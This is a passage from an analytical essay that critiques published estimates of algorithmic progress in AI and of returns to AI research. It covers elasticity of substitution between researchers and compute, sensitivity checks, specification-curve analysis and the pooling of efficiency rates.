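| Exactly one | Return multiplied by the weight on researchers above one |
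| Below one | New ideas becoming easier to find as efficiency rises |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last requirement fairly implausible, because progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

Fixed spending shares correspond to an elasticity of exactly one. Ho and Whitfill apply that case to their own estimates. Compute gets two-thirds of the weight and researchers get one-third, so the estimates fall by a factor of three and all end up below one. In the table of returns above, 0.96 becomes 0.32 and 2.0 becomes 0.67. The weight on compute lowers the result twice, by raising the measured growth of effort and by reducing the share of effort that AI researchers can supply. The return of 1.29 based on staff alone avoids this reduction only because it assumes that research requires no compute.

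Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies increased their compute per employee even faster. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that the two inputs are strong substitutes.

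In a second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

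Neither estimate is conclusive. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The fraction doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but a change over time would bias both results. The assumption is especially a problem for the second estimate, because a constant fraction means that the number of large experiments never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, which helps explain why it fits 98% of the variation.

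The evidence for substitution is also weaker than it looks from the estimate of 2.58. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the elasticity to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below one. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across these checks, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make researchers and compute complements rather than substitutes.

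Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would provide better evidence, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Published returns

Tadepalli compares several published returns, including estimates by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025).

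| Source | Area | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above one, and it depends on an unusual measure of effort. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers on language processing to approximate the number of researchers. When they instead measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute, the estimated return for language models fell by about half, to 0.96. The two measures err in opposite directions because paper counts leave out the growth of experimental compute, while OpenAI's inputs leave out research done elsewhere.

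Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so the denominator of its return is the growth of staff, 0.86 log points a year. The uncertainty range for effort growth is 0.64 to 1.15, and moving from the lower end to the upper end would by itself reduce the return from 1.44 to 0.80. The upper end is Ho and Whitfill's figure with compute included. The lower end was not measured separately. It is 0.86 divided by the ratio of the upper end to 0.86, and it is still three times the sector-wide growth of staff. The true uncertainty about effort is probably wider than this range.

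In Tadepalli's model, a return on efficiency above one is also not enough, because AI systems must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep those tasks from slowing everything else. The return exceeds one in 56% of the simulations, and both conditions hold in 49%.

### Training compute counted as research

One objection to counting compute as research effort is that the same growth enters the calculation twice. In the numerator, the formula a = P/k − g already subtracts the growth of training compute. Ho and Whitfill also treat training compute as a research input, measured by OpenAI's total compute spending, so its growth enters the denominator too. Overstating compute growth therefore makes the numerator too low and the denominator too high. If both growth figures were 0.1 log points too high, the correct return would be about 1.11 instead of the estimated 0.96.

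Counting compute twice is legitimate to the extent that the compute is used for experiments. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. But experiments have to get bigger as models do. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate, the number of full-size experiments stays the same, and only the number of researchers increases. With fixed weights, the test for acceleration then reduces to algorithmic progress divided by staff growth, which gives 1.29 at 3x whatever the weight on compute. The conclusion from a high compute weight therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

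Some of the progress attributed to research in estimating the return may also have come from growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that only 2.6x of the gains over eleven years did not depend on scale. Dividing the annual growth rate of those gains by effort growth of 1.15 gives a return of less than 0.1. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms would soon stop improving models trained on a fixed amount of compute.

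However, they also suggest that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to scale up. If compute were fixed, human or AI researchers would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. The historical returns cannot show how well that search would go, because they come from a period when developers could count on more compute each year.

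## Checking and comparing published estimates

An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress carries over into the estimated return to research and into every forecast that uses the rate. Six checks can expose most of these errors.

1. Recalculate the rate for every plausible compute slope. The results show how wrong the slope would have to be to change the conclusion.
2. Refit without each developer and each influential model, to find out whether one company or one unusual model sets the rate.
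3. Report the rate at two levels of compute. If the two differ, no single yearly factor describes both small and large models.
4. Add back compute that the study left out, to see how much of the gain came from a larger input.
5. Vary the choices together as well as one at a time, because moderate errors can compound.
6. Fix the set of variants before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the variants that give a preferred answer.

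### How wrong the slope can be

The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues implies progress of 5.9x a year, based on score growth of 0.55 units a year, compute growth of 4.5x a year and an average slope of 0.168. The result stays above 2x unless the slope exceeds 0.25. The highest slope they estimated was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.24, and it is probably too high because it includes the effect of better software. This check therefore supports a rate of at least 2x a year, provided the growth figures are right.

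The upper limit is much less certain, because the estimated rate rises steeply as the slope falls. Raising the slope from 0.22 to 0.24 lowers the estimate only from 2.7x to 2.2x, but lowering the slope from 0.12 to 0.10 raises the estimate from 22x to 54x.

Whitfill and colleagues' estimate has a smaller margin. With the same growth in horizons and compute, raising their slope by 28%, from 0.454 to 0.58, would lower their rate from 3.5x to 2x.

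### Leaving out developers, models and benchmarks

All three families behind Ho and colleagues' main slope came from Meta, so excluding Meta would leave no data for the estimate. The nearest substitute is the Alibaba family they added in a second analysis. Its slope of 0.15 gives 8x a year, with a 95% interval of 4x to 20x. This is limited evidence, from one family, that the fast rate isn't peculiar to Meta.

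In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues repeated their estimate without transformers, leaving 127 of about 230 models. The median halving time for the compute needed changed only from 8.4 months to 8.8. However, the 95% interval became so wide that it included a rise in the compute needed, so the result provides little evidence about whether older architectures improved at the same pace.

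The same check works on benchmarks. In 2025, Ho and colleagues refitted their scale 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks, and the yearly improvement stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases. With an unchanged slope, even this fairly narrow range corresponds to algorithmic progress of from 2.9x to 10x a year.

They also looked for signs that developers tune models to particular benchmarks. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies had published than on others, but the gap was not statistically significant. If the gap were real and developers had built it up over two years, true improvement would be 0.49 units a year, and algorithmic progress would be 4.1x instead of 5.9x.

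The start date matters more. The main analysis uses results from 2023 onwards, because earlier ones are sparse. Adding about 100 earlier results lowers the estimated yearly improvement in capability from 0.55 units to 0.42. At the same slope and compute growth, estimated algorithmic progress then falls from 5.9x to 2.7x a year. Ho and colleagues call their findings similar overall, which is fair for the trend in capability but not for algorithmic progress.

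### Two scales and missing compute

Comparing a gain at two scales is only informative if the method allows the gain to change with scale. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that switching to the transformer was worth 6.6x the compute at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2x at 10^25. Their formula multiplies the predicted loss by the same constant for every transformer, which lowers it by about 4.6% at any size. The formula could not have produced a steeper rise in the gain, so the similar figures are not evidence that the gain hardly depends on scale. Over the same range of compute, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their retraining experiments imply that the gain grows about 15-fold.

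Ho and colleagues had too few leading models at different scales in their benchmark study to run this check. Their estimate of 6x a year comes from a mixture of scales, so it is not reliable for models much smaller or larger than those in the data.

Correcting an estimate for uncounted compute is simple when the uncounted operations are as useful as the counted ones. If total training compute grew 6x a year instead of 4.5x, the estimate of 5.9x would fall by the same factor, to 4.4x.

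Later language models can take in longer passages, which lowers their loss because they see more of the preceding text. In rough calculations, Ho and colleagues found that this effect could be 10% to 60% as large as the whole contribution of algorithmic progress. Excluding it would reduce their central estimate from 2.7x a year to between 1.5x and 2.4x. But longer passages became practical partly through better algorithms, so an analyst could also defend including the effect. Researchers should state whether their published rate includes it.

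### Choices made together

In the 1980s, the economist Edward Leamer objected that his colleagues ran many regressions and published the few they liked. His remedy, extreme-bounds analysis, is to define a set of defensible models and report the highest and lowest estimates among them. If these bounds are far apart, researchers need further assumptions to answer the question from the data.

For the 2025 benchmark study, varying one input at a time understates the uncertainty. Varying the improvement in scores across its 95% interval, with the slope fixed, gives 3.2x to 12x a year. Varying the slope between the lowest and highest family estimates gives 3.5x to 22x. Varying both together gives 2.1x to 59x. The evidence allows the values at either end of this last range, but they are unlikely because each requires two errors that push the estimate in the same direction.

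Specification-curve analysis, which the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson developed, shows all the results between the lowest and highest estimates. Researchers list every reasonable combination of choices, estimate each one, and plot the results in order of size with the choices marked underneath. Ho and colleagues published enough variants for a small analysis of this kind. They tried several slopes and two ways of choosing which models to track over time, selecting either those with the highest capability when they appeared or those with the highest software term, meaning the most capability for their compute.

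| Source of the slope | Slope | Rate among the most capable models | Rate among models with the highest software term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models together | 0.22 | 2.7x | 3.5x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x | 4x |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x | 8x |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6x | 9x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x | 30x |

The choice of slope changes the rate by a factor of seven or eight, while the choice of models changes it by a factor of at most 1.6. The median of the ten results is about 5.5x, but it depends on which variants are in the table. Dropping LLaMA 3.1, whose slope Ho and colleagues distrusted, would lower the median to 4.5x.

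This is why researchers should choose the set of variants before estimating any rates. In 2024, Ho and colleagues came closer to this standard than most. They defined 15 variants of their formula and plotted the rates from 14 of them, ordered by how well each variant predicted models left out of the fit. Choosing a variant by its predictions leaves less room for picking a convenient rate, but they could still choose among variants that predicted almost equally well. Anyone who updates such a study can remove this discretion by fixing the variants before the next year's models appear.

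### Why confidence intervals leave out the weights

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary if researchers collected similar data again and analysed it in the same way. It does not include uncertainty about the assumptions of the analysis, which often include the weights.

Ho and colleagues (2025) calculated the intervals for single model families as if each slope were exact. If the average slope of 0.168 were wrong by 20% in either direction, the estimate of 5.9x would become 3.4x or 13x.

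In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues refitted the exponents to each resample of the data, so their interval for the preferred formula includes sampling error in the weights. The interval does not account for the possibility that the formula is wrong, which is why combining the ten best formulas raised the upper limit from 6.3x a year to 256x.

Neither approach allows for Whitfill's objection that developers with better software may choose systematically more or less compute. Adding more models of the same kind to the data wouldn't help, because the interval would only narrow around the wrong value. An analyst can assume a range for the correlation between software quality and compute and recalculate the rate, but the range has to come from outside the regression.

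### Five estimates side by side

The five estimates below differ in what they measure and where their weights come from, so their headline rates are not directly comparable.

| Study | Output measured | Inputs counted | Source of the weights | Headline rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on three text collections | Parameters and tokens | Exponents fitted together with the time trend | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
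| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score combined from 38 benchmarks | Training compute | Slopes within three Meta model families | 6x | 1x to 50x across families |
| Scher, 2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Training compute | No fitted slope; compute gets full weight | 16x to 60x (own estimate 20x) | 2x to 200x (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon on software tasks | Training compute | Slopes within one Meta and one Alibaba family | 3.5x | 1.9x to 37x (95%) |
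| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Loss of retrained models | Training compute | A separate slope for each architecture | 2.1x | 1.8x to 2.6x (sensitivity analysis) |

A narrow range in this table is not a sign of a more reliable estimate. The study with the narrowest range also has the longest extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues controlled their experiments closely, but their range reflects changes to assumptions within one method, while Scher's reflects his overall judgement.

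| Study | Main checks reported | Main checks missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 90 formulas; limits on models from one paper; different tokenisers; fixed-level comparisons | Rate by scale of compute; better text separated from better methods; software that differs between developers |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Several slopes; distilled models added; random subsets of benchmarks; earlier data added | Rate by scale of compute; error in the slope carried into the interval; post-training compute added back |
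| Scher, 2025 | One model removed at a time; less certain compute estimates added or removed; two averages | Compute for teacher models and for answers added back; better text separated out |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Compute adjusted for unbalanced training; a slope that flattens with scale | Slopes from other developers; post-training compute weighted separately |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Components removed singly and together; two scales; different gaps between the exponents | Retraining at large scale; experiments with better text and post-training |

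The first four studies all count the effect of better training text as algorithmic progress, and the three that use capability scores also count most of the effect of post-training. Comparing the studies with one another therefore can't show how much better text and post-training contribute. Another check on the 2024 study added a term for the size of each tokeniser's vocabulary and gave a halving time of 8.0 months, close to the original 8.4.

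### Pooling four rates

An analyst can average several estimates instead of choosing one, which adds another set of weights. To calculate a return to research, Tadepalli averaged four efficiency rates and divided the result by the growth rate of research effort, 0.86 log points a year.

| Estimate | Log points a year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run models at a fixed score | 1.17 | 1/2 |
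| Scale-independent gains from retraining experiments | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Compute needed to train image networks | 0.92 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92, which gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of one for self-sustaining acceleration. Other reasonable choices give returns above or below one.

| Choice | Average rate | Return |
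|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Equal weights | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Scale-independent rate dropped, other weights rescaled | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| Scale-independent rate replaced by the total gain of 3,360x | 1.03 | 1.19 |
| Tadepalli's weights, but a geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Running costs only | 1.17 | 1.36 |

If the other three share the remaining weight equally, the return drops below one once running costs get less than about 38% of the weight. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to building indices such as country rankings, recommends testing an index with other weights, other ways of averaging and some components removed. By that standard, the evidence doesn't show whether the return is above or below one.

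Tadepalli weighted the estimates unequally because only the first measures the efficiency of running models, which determines the supply of AI researchers. That estimate is based on the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, after subtracting improvements in hardware. This evidence is thin, so Tadepalli included the other three estimates, which cover about a decade and measure operations directly, to make the result more stable.

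These four estimates measure different quantities, so averaging them would not reduce error as it does with noisy measurements of the same quantity. For example, developers can reduce the compute needed to run a model by training a small model for much longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using ten times less compute per answer takes 10 to 100 times more compute in training. This raises efficiency in running models but lowers it in training them, so an average of the two rates would describe neither.

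The scale-independent rate is an even worse fit, because it covers only one part of training progress, while the rate for language models, with which it is averaged, covers the whole. It also assigns the transformer no value without more compute, although Gundlach and colleagues found a large gain at the scale where developers adopted it. It would be clearer to calculate the return separately for each rate, which gives 1.36, 0.10, 1.15 and 1.07 in the order of the table, and then argue about which one answers the question.

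The pooled range doesn't reflect this disagreement, because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source but doesn't add the distance between sources. The resulting 95% range runs from 0.42 to 2.02 and excludes one of the four rates that went into it. If each simulated rate were instead drawn from a single source, with the weights as probabilities, the bottom of the range would fall to about 0.07. By a rough calculation, about 57% of draws would still give an efficiency return above one, compared with 56% in the paper, so here the pooling affects the range much more than the headline probability.

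### Which input matters most

Tadepalli then used variance-based sensitivity analysis to find out which of six uncertain inputs matters most. The simulation draws a value for each input 200,000 times and records a one if AI research accelerates by itself and a zero if it doesn't. The result is a one in 49% of the draws, close to the 50% at which a yes-or-no outcome is most uncertain.

The analysis calculates how much the variance in that outcome would fall, on average, if somebody learned the true value of one input. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerate, so knowing that the true rate is in that group would remove all the variance. Among the fastest fifth, 85% accelerate, so knowing that the true rate is in that group would leave about half the variance.

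| Input learned | Share of the variance removed |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research effort | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths | 2% |
| How well AI and human work substitute for each other | 2% |
| Software's share of the growth in time horizons | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |
| All except efficiency progress, together | 24% |

Learning only the efficiency rate removes 45% of the uncertainty, and learning only everything else removes 24%. The remaining 31% comes from how the efficiency rate combines with the other inputs, so removing it requires knowing both. For example, a middling efficiency rate is enough if research effort grew slowly but not if it grew quickly.

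These percentages depend on the ranges used in the simulation. Efficiency progress matters more than research effort largely because it varies almost fivefold across its range, while effort varies less than twofold. If the range for effort extended down to the sector-wide staff growth of 0.21 log points a year, it would be the wider of the two on a log scale. The analysis also fixes the pooling weights at one-half and one-sixth, although switching to equal weights moves the central return across the threshold. It draws the inputs independently, even though faster algorithmic progress would probably raise both efficiency and software's share of the growth in time horizons. The conclusion that better measurement of efficiency would be especially valuable looks sound, but the 45% figure is specific to this set-up.

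### Whether the methods agree independently

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This is a judgement, and he suggests that it might change from day to day. He is more confident that the compute needed falls "several times" a year, because different approaches agree on this and he doubts that the agreement is a coincidence.

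Agreement between estimates is strong evidence only if their methods could have gone wrong independently. If five estimates have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, their average is less precise than the average of two such estimates with unrelated errors.

The recent estimates share a good deal:

- Scher and Ho and colleagues (2025) both use Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and Gundlach and colleagues use its trend for leading models to choose the scale of their extrapolation.
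- Meta's Llama models supply all the slopes in the 2025 benchmark study and half of those for time horizons, and they also appear in Scher's data.
- Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of their time horizons from benchmark scores, and Ho and colleagues' combined score explains 85% of the variation in measured horizons.
- Ho himself led two of the five studies.

If Epoch AI's figures understated the yearly growth of compute by a factor of 1.5, every estimate that subtracts this growth would be too high by the same factor, and the estimates would agree with each other just as closely.

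Converting the benchmark study's results to time horizons tests whether it agrees with the time-horizon study. According to Ho and colleagues, each unit on their scale adds 3.69 log points to the time horizon, so their average slope of 0.168 is equivalent to 0.62 for horizons, well above the 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues estimated. Growth also differs, with horizons growing by 1.19 log points a year from 2019 to 2025, while benchmark growth of 0.55 units a year since 2023 converts to 2.03 log points a year. The table combines each slope with each growth figure, using compute growth of 3.9x a year for the longer period and 4.5x for the recent one.

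| Slope | Growth over 2019 to 2025 | Growth since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues, 0.454 | 3.5x | 19x |
| Ho and colleagues, 0.62 after conversion | 1.8x | 5.9x |

The published rates, 3.5x and about 6x, look similar because one study combines a low slope with slow growth and the other combines a high slope with fast growth. If both teams had used the same period, their estimates would have differed by a factor of two to three.

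Similar totals can also hide disagreement about the parts. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of the total gain, about 22,000x, is close to the 17,000x that Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply once gains from better text and tokenisation are included. But the two studies differ widely on the transformer, the largest single improvement of the period. Ho and colleagues credit it with 7.2x of their total (95% interval 3.3x to 46x) and Gundlach and colleagues with 352x, so at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

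The estimates that have least in common with the others are also the lowest. Retraining language models gives 2.1x a year, and studies of image recognition give 1.7x to 2.5x. These estimates leave out post-training and most improvements in training text, so they don't contradict faster software progress. However, the case for rates well above 3x a year therefore depends mainly on estimates from capability scores, whose methods overlap the most.

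Ho's central figure of 10x is also higher than the geometric mean of the four estimates he lists that mainly concern pre-training, which is 5.4x (the estimates are 3x, 3x, 6x and 16x). He arrives at 10x after allowing for post-training, for which he has only Anthropic's informal figure of 3x and estimates of single techniques. This risks counting some gains twice, because the three newer estimates already include some gains from post-training.

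His interval is easier to defend than his central figure. It covers all four estimates and, if his uncertainty is symmetrical on a log scale, implies about a one-in-six chance that the true rate is below 3x. The chance should be at least that high, because Whitfill's objection applies to all the estimates from existing models, and the experiments that avoid it give about 2x.
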